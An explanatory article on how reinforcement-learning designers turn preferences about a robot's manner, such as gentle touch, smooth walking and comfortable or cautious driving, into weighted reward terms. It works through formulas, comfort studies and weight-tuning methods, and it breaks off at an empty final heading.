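# Encoding preferences about how a robot acts as reward terms

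## How a robot learns from rewards, and where preferences about manner come in

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A designer writes a rule that assigns a number, called the reward, to what the machine does at each moment, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Engineers use this method to teach robots skills that are hard to program by hand, such as walking, grasping and driving. But people who live or work with robots also care how the job gets done. They want a robot hand to be gentle with a peach and a car to brake without throwing its passengers forward. Designers usually express such preferences by adding terms to the reward, and most of the resulting problems come from how the training works.

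### A hand and a block

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a five-fingered robot hand with 20 motors and 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move). The hand had to press a single block in front of it with any fingerpad, using more than 5 newtons of force, roughly the weight of half a litre of water.

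Twenty times a second, the hand's controller receives the *state*, a list of numbers that describes the situation, here the positions and speeds of the joints and the readings of the touch sensors. It responds with an *action*, here 20 numbers that shift the joints' target positions. The *policy* is the learned rule that picks an action for each state. In this case it is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. The *reward* is +1 when the force passes 5 newtons, which also ends the attempt, and 0 at every other time step.

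Training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over one attempt. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), gives the usual version, in which later rewards count for less:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps a second, a press that succeeds after one second is worth about 0.8 at the start, and one that succeeds after five seconds is worth a little under 0.4. A fast press therefore scores better than a slow one, even though the designer has written nothing about speed. Without discounting, this preference for speed disappears. An exercise in the same chapter describes a maze robot that earns +1 for escaping, with no discount, and shows no improvement because every escape earns exactly 1, whether it takes a minute or a day. The common fix is a reward of −1 for each step spent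 in the maze.

None of this helps until a finger touches the block. An untrained policy moves the fingers more or less at random, so nearly every attempt gets no reward. Engineers call a reward this rare *sparse*. Progress depends on *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known, and on touching the block early by luck.

### What the robot achieves and how it does so

The robot gets the same +1 whether its finger eases onto the block over several seconds or goes from no contact to full force within a twentieth of a second.

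Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, compare a style to an adverb that modifies a verb. Their example is a cleaning robot, which should clean quietly while the baby sleeps and quickly when guests are about to arrive. The room ends up clean either way. Calling these two separate tasks would play down what they share, and would hide the whole range of quieter and quicker ways of cleaning that lies between. So the reward keeps one fixed part for the task and adds a variable part for manner:

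total reward = task reward + w₁ × style term₁ + w₂ × style term₂ + …

The *task reward* measures how well the robot achieves its goal. Each *style term* measures some aspect of how the robot acts while pursuing that goal, and the *weight* w in front of the term sets how much it counts relative to the other terms in the sum. A style term that subtracts reward for unwanted behavior is called a *penalty*.

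Engineers commonly train robots on a weighted sum of this kind. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23.5-kilogram bicycle robot, built to hop, ride wheelies and turn front flips, that learned from one. Task rewards, such as following a commanded speed, have the highest weights. The remaining terms are fairly typical: a target body posture, and penalties on leaning too far, joint torque, abrupt changes in the commands, contact force and high-frequency jitter. The designers class posture as "style" and torque as "regularisation", but both are style terms in the formula's sense because they concern how the robot moves.

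A reward can include a preference about how a robot moves, even though the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". The same chapter describes a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, and a small negative reward at each time step for jerky motion. The two passages are compatible because the rule concerns means to a goal. A chess program should earn reward for winning and none for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The arm's owner wants smooth motion for itself, not as a way to place more objects, and might well accept a few objects fewer per hour to get it.

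### Why the task reward alone gives fast, forceful motion

A policy trained only on the task tends not to act moderately, partly for an algebraic reason. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) takes the argument from optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best control signal for a system. Suppose a motor's command *a* can lie anywhere between −1 (full reverse) and +1 (full forward), and enters the equations of motion linearly. Let *k* be the future reward that one extra unit of command would bring at a given moment. The part of the objective that depends on the command is then *k* × *a*. If *k* is positive, the best command is +1, and if *k* is negative, it is −1, however small *k* is. A moderate command can do as well only when *k* is exactly zero. The motor therefore switches between its two extremes, which engineers call *bang-bang control*.

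With a penalty of *a*² for effort, the quantity to maximise becomes *k* × *a* − *a*², which peaks at *a* = *k*/2 as long as that lies within the motor's range. The best command is now small when *k* is small. The form of the penalty also matters. With a penalty of |*a*|, the best policy leaves the motor off while *k* lies between −1 and 1 and runs it at full power outside that range.

The derivation assumes continuous time and predictable physics, so it is only a guide for a real robot. Seyde and colleagues also examined trained policies on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of test tasks. Policies that were free to choose any command kept choosing the extremes, especially on a spinning finger, a two-legged walker and a four-legged runner. The researchers then used four different learning algorithms to train policies limited to the two extremes, and these did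 about as well on most tasks. The results were different for a cart that had to swing up a pole and balance it, a task whose reward did include an action penalty. That policy used full power for the swing and near-zero commands once the pole was upright. The benchmark's score doesn't treat a violent policy as a mistake, because it doesn't account for worn gears, wasted energy or the object the robot is holding.

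Huang and colleagues describe the same tendency as a hazard for physical robots, where high speed means high *impact*, which they define as the increase in sensed force from one time step to the next. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) attributes a related problem, jitter, to the tendency of reinforcement learning to exploit high-frequency signals for task reward. It identifies a penalty on the rate of change of the actions as the most common remedy on four-legged and humanoid robots. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still list oscillating actions as an obstacle to using learned policies on real machines.

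*Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of whole-body control for humanoids, tested a policy trained without smoothness penalties in its reward. The policy succeeded more often at following motions held out from its training, but its actions varied far more. On 4309 of 4319 motion clips, they also carried more high-frequency energy than those of the comparison controller. The penalties had been reducing task performance, and without them, training gave up smoothness to follow the motions more successfully.

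Leaving a quantity out of an objective therefore has the same effect as declaring that it does not matter. In the stock example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot that earns reward only for moving a box will probably knock over the vase in its path. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, the objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise an included one and improve the objective, so the state could not be final.

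The hand's scarce resource is time, and pressing gently takes more of it. Where the gentle route is also the quickest, training on the task reward will find it by accident. The theorem assumes that resources are scarce and optimisation is complete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also say that driving the attributes left out of the reward to their minimum need not be a bad outcome.

### Hints for learning and wishes about conduct

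Designers also use *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards that speed up learning but don't express anything people want. Since the hand rarely hits the block by chance, its designer might add a small reward whenever a fingertip gets closer. Nobody cares about the distance itself, but rewarding progress helps the hand learn to reach the block.

A hint can backfire if the designer rewards the robot for every moment spent near the block. The best policy may then be to hover beside it for ever, because a successful press ends the attempt and stops the rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and gives the robot the difference in potential as a reward whenever it moves from one state to another. A finger that approaches and then retreats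 loses the reward it gained, and the policy that was best without the hint is still best with it. They also proved that, apart from rescaling all rewards, no other kind of addition guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the task.

A style term, unlike a hint, has to change which policy is best. A gentleness penalty that left the ranking of policies unchanged would be useless. A rough test is to imagine removing a term after training has found the best possible policy. The designer could remove every hint and lose nothing, but if they removed the gentleness penalty and resumed training, the slamming would return.

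How to group reward terms depends on the purpose of the grouping. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) splits the reward into a base part, which holds the task reward and any shaping, and an auxiliary part for desired behaviour. A single weight *w* balances the two, so the total is (1 − *w*) × base + *w* × auxiliary. Shaping goes in the base part because the aim is for the robot to learn the task first. Someone judging the finished robot would keep the task reward and the behaviour terms and drop the shaping.

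In driving, it can be hard to tell whether a reward term is shaping or a preference about manner. Designers often reward a car for staying near the centre of its lane. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, count this as shaping, a rule of thumb for driving well, and they found shaping of some kind in 13 of the 19 published studies they reviewed. But a passenger may dislike drifting about the lane even on an empty road, and for that passenger centring is part of a good ride. A penalty on lane changes is even harder to classify. Knox and colleagues treat it as shaping too, and observe that it would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. But Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list "not changing lanes too often" among the things drivers want.

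Knox and colleagues concede that the boundary is unclear when nobody has written down the true objective. Mistaking a hint for part of that objective can still make a robot behave badly. A car that burns extra fuel to avoid a collision gives up one thing people want for another they want more. But if centring was only a hint, a car that passes too close to a cyclist to stay centred gives up safety for nothing. If the passenger does value centring, the manoeuvre may be just as wrong, but the mistake is then that centring has too much weight.

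### Where the idea came from

Control engineers encoded preferences about manner before reinforcement learning did. They write *cost functions*, which they minimise, whereas reinforcement learning maximises reward. In the 1950s and 1960s they showed that bang-bang control is optimal when the only aim is to finish in minimum time. In biology, Hogan used a cost on manner in 1984 to explain primate limb movements, supposing that they minimise *jerk*, the rate of change of acceleration.

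Abbeel and Ng described highway driving by a set of features, such as the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car, and treated a driving style as a set of reward weights on those features. Their simulated styles ranged from "nice", which put avoiding collisions first, to "nasty", which hit as many cars as possible. Although they could both drive, they did not believe they could write down the right weights for driving well, so their program inferred weights from demonstrations. Fifteen years later, Huang and colleagues cited driving style as the precedent for using a penalty to make a robot hand gentle. Engineers had minimised impacts before, typically with accurate models of the contact, but the penalty method needed only touch readings and practice.

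### The decisions a designer faces

The designer of such a reward first has to measure the preference, which means turning "gentle" into a number that sensors can supply at each time step. The designer then has to weight that number against the task and every other preference. For a car, Knox and colleagues name progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear and the passengers' experience, among others. Next, the policy has to train under the full reward, and a robot hand that is penalized before it has ever earned the +1 may learn to touch nothing.

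Some preferences may work better as a *hard limit*, which the robot may not cross however much reward it would gain. Bokser and colleagues end a training attempt immediately if the bicycle robot lands too fast or demands too much torque, because either could break the hardware on the real machine. Owners may also want to adjust the robot's style later, for example when a baby is asleep, so Capobianco and colleagues train their agents across a range of reward weights to let users do this. Once training is finished, someone has to check the policy for *loopholes*, behavior that raises the reward but goes against the designer's intention.

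## Turning words such as gentle or cautious into measured quantities

A robot has sensors for force, speed, position and joint angle, but not for gentleness or caution. The designer therefore needs a formula that uses the available readings and whose value rises in roughly the situations where people would object. Any such formula covers only part of what "gentle" or "cautious" means, so it helps to know what each one leaves out.

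### How fast the force rises

For the block-pressing hand, Huang and colleagues took gentleness to mean low impact, which they compute at every time step:

m = max(0, next force − present force)

Subtracting m from the reward at every step would penalize a slam and a slow press equally, as long as the force never drops on the way. A finger that goes from 0 to 5 newtons in one step has a single impact of 5. A finger that gets there in ten equal steps has ten impacts of 0.5, which also add up to 5.

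The penalty therefore has to grow faster than the impact. Huang and colleagues get this by giving each impact an acceptability between 0 and 1:

a(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(2(m − 2)))

penalty = −(1 − a(m)) × m

Acceptability is close to 1 for tiny impacts, one half at 2 newtons, and close to 0 for large ones. The paper's text describes it as an increasing function, but the formula decreases as impact rises, which is necessary for the penalty to work. For the one-step slam, a(5) is about 0.0025, so nearly the whole impact counts and the penalty is 4.99. In the ten-step press, each impact of 0.5 has an acceptability of 0.95 and a penalty of 0.024, for a total of 0.24.

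| Time taken to reach 5 N | Impact per step | Total cost for one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 5 N | 4.99 |
| 2 steps (0.1 s) | 2.5 N | 3.66 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1 N | 0.60 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.5 N | 0.24 |
| 100 steps (5 s) | 0.05 N | 0.10 |

Most of the saving comes in the first quarter of a second. After half a second, further patience gains the hand almost nothing.

The two constants in the formula, both set to 2, fix where the curve turns and how sharply. Huang and colleagues write that the curve would ideally follow the probability of damage to the robot or the object, and that a robot could learn it from things it had broken. They had too little damage data for that, so they chose a smooth S-shaped curve. Real objects can break more abruptly than this curve suggests. In a later experiment, they simulated a fragile block that breaks at any impact above 3 newtons.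 The formula gives a penalty of 2.49 for an impact of 2.9 newtons, which the block survives, and 2.79 for 3.1 newtons, which destroys it.

Steady squeezing incurs no penalty. Once the hand is holding a peach in a steady 30-newton grip, the force is no longer rising, so m stays at zero for as long as the hand holds on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only one aspect of gentleness, and suggest also penalising total force and motor torque. The simulated hand's sensors are on its fingertips, so the sum also leaves out any blow from a knuckle.

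The penalty also depends on the time step, which is easier to overlook. At 20 readings a second, a slam that lasts a twentieth of a second falls within one step and receives a penalty of 4.99. At 200 readings a second, the same slam would be spread over ten steps, and the same formula would return 0.24. Anyone who reuses the formula on a robot with a faster controller has to change the constants.

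### A preferred range of touch

A robot that scratches someone's itch has to press neither too hard nor too lightly. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, built a set of simulated care tasks in which a robot arm scratches, washes, feeds or brushes the teeth of a simulated person, or lifts that person's weak arm. The person has a preferred range of contact force, by default 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, and a preferred range of speed for the tip of the robot's arm, by default 6 to 14 centimetres a second. Inside the range the robot earns the full preference reward, which counts as 1. Outside it the reward is

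exp(−(x − c)² / (2w²))

where x is the measured force or speed, c the middle of the range and w half its width.

For force, c is 2.5 and w is 1. The reward is down to 0.14 at 4.5 newtons and 0.01 at 5.5 newtons. It drops abruptly by almost two fifths as the force passes 3.5 newtons, because the bell curve is already down to 0.61 at the edge of the range. The width sets both the size of the range and how quickly the reward falls outside it. A simulated person with a narrow range therefore always tolerates little outside it, although a real person might have a precise favourite and not mind much about missing it.

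This term gives almost no reward for a constant 8 newtons, so it discourages the steady squeeze that the impact formula does not detect. However, it gives full reward for a slam that goes from no contact to 3 newtons in a single step, because 3 newtons is within the range. Hinckeldey and colleagues add a separate penalty, with a default weight of 0.03, each time the contact force rises past 0.1 newtons. This penalty is meant to discourage poking in favour of sustained contact, and it is the same for a soft new touch as for a hard one.

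When Hinckeldey and colleagues train a population of simulated people, they vary the force limits, drawing each person's lower limit from between 1 and 2 newtons and the upper limit from between that lower limit and 5 newtons. These preferences can conflict with the task. The task reward for brushing teeth peaks at a contact force of 1 newton, where the default force preference would give only about a third of its maximum reward. A designer who measures manner and task performance separately has to check that both can be satisfied at once.

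### Effort and smoothness in walking robots

Designers of walking robots usually want motion that looks calm, motors that stay cool, and joints that last. *Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) gives the full reward used to train policies for up to 50 legged robots. The reward has 23 terms, 19 of them penalties. Below are the terms most relevant to effort and smoothness, with the two main task rewards for comparison. Joint quantities are averages over the robot's joints.

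| What the term measures | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded velocity (reward) | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 2.0 |
| Following the commanded turning rate (reward) | exp(−error² / 0.25) | 1.0 |
| Torque | torque² | 0.0004 |
| Mechanical power | torque × joint speed, if positive | 0.0004 |
| Joint speed | speed² | 0.0004 |
| Joint acceleration | acceleration² | 0.000005 |
| Change of action | (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | 3.0 |
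| Change in the change of action | (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)² | 0.1 |
| Slipping feet | sliding speed², while touching the ground | 0.1 |

*Torque* is the turning force at a joint. If the penalty is torque squared, one joint exerting 10 newton-metres is penalised twice as much as two joints exerting 5 each, so the policy earns more reward by spreading the load across joints. A robot holding a motionless crouch incurs a torque penalty because its knees must support it, but it incurs no penalty on mechanical power because nothing moves.

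Joint acceleration and change of action both concern smoothness. Acceleration describes what the joints did, including any shock from a foot hitting the ground, while change of action describes only what the policy commanded. If a command rises steadily by 0.1 per step, the change of action is 0.1 each time. If the command instead flips between +0.05 and −0.05, the change is still 0.1 in size at every step, so this term penalizes the steady sweep and the rattle equally. The last action term penalizes the change in that change, and its squared value is 0.04 for the rattle and zero for the sweep. With the published weights, however, the difference is small. The total action penalty per step is 0.034 for the rattle and 0.030 for the sweep, before the scaling by time-step length that applies to every term.

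The largest of the three weights is 600,000 times the smallest because the quantities have different units, but the resulting penalties can be similar. A torque of 10 newton-metres at every joint gives a penalty of 0.04, an acceleration of 100 radians per second squared gives 0.05, and an action change of 0.1 gives 0.03. Judging a designer's priorities therefore requires multiplying each weight by a typical value of its quantity.

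A robot could score well on every line of this table and still walk in a way that people find odd or menacing. In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) consider rewards for nuanced styles of movement inherently difficult to write, and object that handcrafted terms tend to be tied to one task. For example, one of the heavier penalties in Bohlinger and Peters's list keeps the body at a nominal height, which suits walking but would be wrong for a robot that has to duck under a table.

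### Caution on the road

Cautious driving is largely a matter of how much room a car leaves itself. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained a simulated car to follow passengers' requests for fast or comfortable driving, and used two standard measures of that room.

*Time to collision* is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and travelling 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Braoui and colleagues apply no penalty above 2 seconds. Below that, the reward term is the natural logarithm of half the time to collision. It is −0.69 at one second and −1.39 at half a second, and it falls without limit as the time approaches zero.

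Time to collision misses tailgating when both cars travel at the same speed. Two cars travelling at 30 metres per second with a three-metre gap between them are not closing, so they have no time to collision and no penalty. *Time headway* covers this case. It is the distance from the follower's front to the leader's front divided by the follower's speed, which is about a quarter of a second for these two cars.

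Braoui and colleagues rewarded headway using a curve fitted to 1,341 episodes of people following other cars. The more common a headway was among those drivers, the higher its reward. The curve peaks at about 1.3 seconds with a value of 0.66. It gives 0.07 for half a second, which is tailgating, and only 0.09 for three seconds, which many nervous passengers would welcome. The curve reflects how drivers usually behave, but people who ask for caution often want the car to behave differently. The comfort mode keeps the same curve and halves its weight.

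A collision penalty can also depend on how severe the crash is. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies by *self-play*, in simulations where copies of one policy drive all the cars. In their most careful setting, the penalty for a collision is 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second, which gives 3.1 at walking pace, 4 at 10 metres per second and 6 at 30. A car has nine times as much kinetic energy at 30 metres per second as at 10, so the penalty rises far more slowly than the severity of the crash. But a policy that cannot avoid a collision still receives a smaller penalty if it brakes first.

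Comfort depends on acceleration and jerk. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) computes both from the car's actual motion rather than from the policy's commands. Forward acceleration is the change in speed over a time step. Sideways acceleration is speed multiplied by the rate at which the car turns, so on a given bend it grows with the square of the speed. Jerk is calculated separately for each direction. In one widely used simulator that the paper examines, a policy could switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second. Policies trained with such freedom looked safe when judged only by their number of collisions, but they had learned to avoid collisions by braking and swerving abruptly at the last second, well outside even aggressive human driving.

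### A threshold or a square

There are two common ways to penalise jerk and acceleration. Rowe and colleagues use thresholds. In their careful setting, a car loses 0.05 at each tenth of a second for each of three limits it exceeds: 3 m/s² for forward or braking acceleration, 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration, and 5 m/s³ for jerk in either direction. Braoui and colleagues subtract the square of the jerk in their comfort mode.

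A car braking from a steady speed can reach a deceleration of 2.4 m/s² quickly or slowly. The table shows both kinds of penalty for this build-up, calculated in time steps of a tenth of a second.

| Time to reach 2.4 m/s² | Jerk | Threshold cost | Sum of squared jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 s | 1 m/s³ | 0 | 24 |
| 0.8 s | 3 m/s³ | 0 | 72 |
| 0.4 s | 6 m/s³ | 0.20 | 144 |
| 0.1 s | 24 m/s³ | 0.05 | 576 |

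The threshold term gives the first two rows the same penalty, so it doesn't favor the smoother one. It puts the last two in the wrong order because it counts the steps spent above the threshold, not how far above it they are. The most violent jolt ends sooner, so it gets a smaller penalty than a moderately abrupt one. Rowe and colleagues' simulator mostly avoids this problem because its controls offer only two levels of longitudinal jerk, 4 m/s³ in either direction and 15 m/s³ for hard braking. Their jerk condition in effect penalizes use of the emergency brake. With finer controls, the ordering in the table would matter.

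The squared penalty puts all four in the expected order, but it keeps rewarding extra smoothness. Stretching the build-up from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds would halve the penalty again, though hardly anyone would feel the difference and the car would need more road. The penalty also has no upper limit. In Braoui and colleagues' comfort mode, going from steady speed to full braking within one of their one-second steps incurs a penalty of 9, over three times the penalty for letting the time to collision fall to half a second. Only a separate, large penalty for actual collisions offsets this. Rowe and colleagues' thresholds cap the comfort penalty for any single step of braking at 0.15, which leaves the car freer to brake hard when someone steps into the road.

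Braoui and colleagues first used a distance threshold, penalising the car if it failed to brake within a fixed distance of a red light or an occupied crossing. The car stopped too early when the distance was long, but learned to get past the penalty and break the rule when they shortened it. They eventually placed an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line, so that the usual measures for following another car applied and the required braking increased gradually.

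### Where the comfort limits come from

The evidence does not establish that discomfort begins at 3 m/s², and some of it concerns a different question.

In *Toward a Comfortable Driving Experience for a Self-Driving Shuttle Bus*, Bae, Moon and Seo (2019) limited their bus to 0.9 m/s² of acceleration and 0.6 m/s³ of jerk in every horizontal direction. They took their criteria from public transport and tested the resulting speed planner in software, without riders. One of the studies they cite measured how much acceleration people can withstand before losing their balance. Bae and co-workers later extended the approach to a set of driver profiles. Rothenhäusler and colleagues, who now use these profiles, explain that the strictest is based on data about freestanding passengers losing their posture, the normal one on thresholds for seated occupants, and the aggressive one on the extremes of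 observed human driving. The profiles therefore differ in the kind of data behind them as well as in the level of comfort, and the aggressive one doesn't draw on passengers' responses at all.

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) describes a more direct test. The researchers seated 23 university staff and students, with an average age of 29, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, the participants felt 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and to either side, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerks up to 15 m/s³. They rated the discomfort of each push against a reference push worth 100, so a push twice as unpleasant scored 200. Afterwards they said which of their numbers corresponded to "excellent", "good", "so-so", "terrible" and three grades in between.

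For the typical participant, a forward push stopped being "excellent" at 0.28 m/s², "good" at 0.89 and "so-so" at 1.23, and became "terrible" at 2.12. These limits were 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways pushes and 0.10 lower for backward ones. The 2.12 figure is an extrapolation, since no push in the experiment exceeded 2 m/s².

Among the 18 participants for whom jerk made a detectable difference, higher jerk went with more discomfort in 6 and less in 12. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain the difference. The experiment's design may partly explain it, because for a given peak acceleration, a push with more jerk is also shorter. Some participants said the sharpest pushes were over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the kick. De Winkel and colleagues did not test the sudden, block-shaped acceleration of abrupt braking, and they do not rule out that strong jerk makes a ride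 worse. Still, their results do not support penalising jerk on the assumption that everyone dislikes it.

De Winkel and colleagues also review earlier work on comfort limits. In a 1976 survey of public transport, Hoberock put the acceptable range of steady acceleration at about 1.1 to 1.5 m/s² and doubted that passengers would accept jerk above 2.9 m/s³. Förstberg, studying Swedish trains in 2000, found that a fifth of passengers reported discomfort at a sideways jerk of 0.42 m/s³. With a different filter on the same kind of measurement, the limit was 1.18 m/s³. Jerk is calculated from the difference between neighbouring readings, which amplifies noise, so researchers smooth the signal first. The choice of filter can change a comfort limit almost threefold, so a threshold from such a study means little unless the robot's software filters its readings in the same way.

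| Source | Acceleration limit (m/s²) | Jerk limit (m/s³) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.6 | Criteria for public transport |
| Hoberock | 1.1–1.5 | 2.9 | Survey of public transport |
| de Winkel and colleagues | 1.23 (end of "so-so") | No consistent effect | 23 people in a simulator |
| Rowe and colleagues | 3 | 5 | Threshold in a training reward |

The limits in the training reward are far looser than those from the studies of passengers. De Winkel and colleagues cite a large study of everyday driving in which only 1% of acceleration events exceeded 2.85 m/s², and in their own recordings from The Hague the corresponding figure was 2.2 m/s². A term that starts at 3 m/s² therefore applies only to driving that is rare on real roads. The typical participant in the simulator would already have called the ride terrible at accelerations well below that. The term may still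 be useful for suppressing wild manoeuvres, but calling it "comfort" overstates what it captures.

Measuring acceleration also misses discomfort that the pushes themselves don't cause. Participants in the simulator said that not knowing when the next push would come was unpleasant in itself, and a view of the road might have helped. Engineers at Motional, a driverless car company, say that jerk and acceleration are easy to measure, but that a comfortable distance from the next vehicle is much harder because it depends on the shape of the road and on whether there is a concrete wall on the other side. Some of the company's trained staff ride along and use a tablet to log each moment that makes them uneasy.

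## Choosing the weights and checking on paper what they prefer

Once jerk, impact and distance each have a formula, the designer chooses weights that set how much of one is worth how much of another. In the comfort mode that Braoui and colleagues wrote by hand, the car's reward at each one-second step is 1.5 times the ratio of its speed to the speed limit, minus the square of its jerk. Driving at the limit instead of at 80% of it adds 0.3 per second, and one second at a jerk of 1 m/s³ subtracts 1. Such a jolt therefore raises the total reward only if it lets the car spend more than about three seconds at the faster speed. The formula commits the car to this trade, though only some passengers would want it.

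A designer cannot work out from the exchange rate alone how much the driving will change. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy under many weight settings, then started from the weights of a "normal" driver and changed one at a time.

| Weight changed | What it should affect | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, 3 to 0.3 | At-fault collisions | 3.7% of drives | 4.9% |
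| Comfort, 0.015 to 0 | Comfort violations per drive | 0.62 | 5.12 |
| Lane centring, 0.02 to 0 | Distance from lane centre | 0.42 m | 0.47 m |
| Lane alignment, 0.013 to 0.00025 | Share of time misaligned | 0.100 | 0.099 |

Dropping the comfort term also made the car 0.84 m/s faster on average. Cutting the alignment weight had no clear effect, apparently because other terms already kept the car pointing along its lane. The change to the collision weight is smaller than it looks because the penalty also includes a tenth of the car's speed. At 10 m/s, the penalty falls from 4 to 1.3.

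*Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that varying the weights of a driving planner barely changed its benchmark performance, but removing terms noticeably reduced it. Rough weights may be good enough when the terms seldom conflict. The weights matter most when the car must choose between taking a risk and giving up progress, and a benchmark may contain few such moments.

### Trial and error

Most designers train a policy, watch it, adjust the weights and train again. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that 92% of 24 expert practitioners did so for their most recent reward.

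The method is popular because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how heavily to penalise a jolt. It also exposes gross failures early, which Knox and colleagues suspect is why they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in published work on driving. They object that the weights end up fitted to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and by then nobody is checking whether the weights still suit the training. A later comparison between algorithms will also favour the one used for the tuning.

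They accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune shaping freely, as long as it stays separate from the true reward. A designer may also revise the true reward after learning something about what people want, for example that late braking frightens passengers even if the car stops in time. Halving the crash penalty because the car won't move fits neither case, because it changes the goal to suit the algorithm.

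### A fixed share for each term

Another approach is to scale every term to the same range and then assign weights by priority. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) scale each term to between 0 and 1 in size. They give progress and collision risk a weight of 1, driving style (speed and lane position) a weight of 1/4, and comfort a weight of 1/16. Readers can see the order of priorities from the weights, and changing the units of a measurement no longer changes its influence.

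Scaling the terms hides the exchange rates between them but doesn't remove them. The comfort term averages three ratios, one of which is acceleration divided by a maximum of 8 m/s². An acceleration of 2 m/s², close to what the typical participant in de Winkel and colleagues' simulator called terrible, therefore lowers the reward by 1/3 × 2/8 × 1/16, or about 0.005 per step. Progress is the car's speed divided by a maximum of 6 m/s, so driving just 0.03 m/s faster offsets that penalty, a trade few passengers would accept.

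Abouelazm and colleagues also set the most consequential weight outside the scheme. They multiply the rewards for arriving, crashing and leaving the road by 50, a number they found by experiment.

### Money as a common unit

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The reward would then estimate the net profit of a drive to everyone it affects. Non-financial outcomes would be priced by what people would pay for them. Some of these prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which puts a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. Other outcomes are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and it also uses police and court resources.

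In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024) priced the reward terms in euros for a simulated truck on a 2.2-kilometre stretch of highway. Electricity cost €0.50 per kilowatt-hour and the driver €50 an hour. Arriving earned €2.78, a 20% margin over the cost of an ideal trip. A crash cost €1,000, the part of an insurance claim that the owner pays.

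The trained truck averaged 2.4 m/s and arrived on 3.6% of its trips. When the researchers multiplied the revenue by 36, it averaged 18.2 m/s and arrived on 98.8%. The faster policy is also better under the original prices. Without discounting, the slow truck loses about €37 a trip and the fast one about €9. These totals leave out near-collisions, whose frequency the paper doesn't report. Most of both losses comes from crashes and driving off the road, which ended 3% of the slow truck's trips and 0.8% of the fast one's. The truck therefore crawled because training failed to find the better policy, not because of the prices. Discounting probably contributed, since at 1% a second the revenue from a two-minute trip is worth only about €0.80 at the start.

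The factor of 36 solved the learning problem, but it made arrival worth €100, a price no one pays. The crash price is also questionable, because an owner's insurance payment leaves out the people in the other car. If one crash in a thousand killed somebody, the American figure would add $11,600 to the average cost of a crash.

A designer can use prices to work out the right answer for simple cases. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, calculated that the cheapest constant speed for their truck was 24.04 m/s. Driving slower adds more to the driver's wages than it saves in electricity, and driving faster adds more to the electricity bill than it saves in wages. On an empty road, the costs of their learned policies closely matched the calculated costs. They consider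 tuning weights by hand tedious and difficult, so they kept safety, time and energy as separate sums of money during training, which allowed the trade-off to be chosen afterwards.

### When a weighted sum is the wrong form

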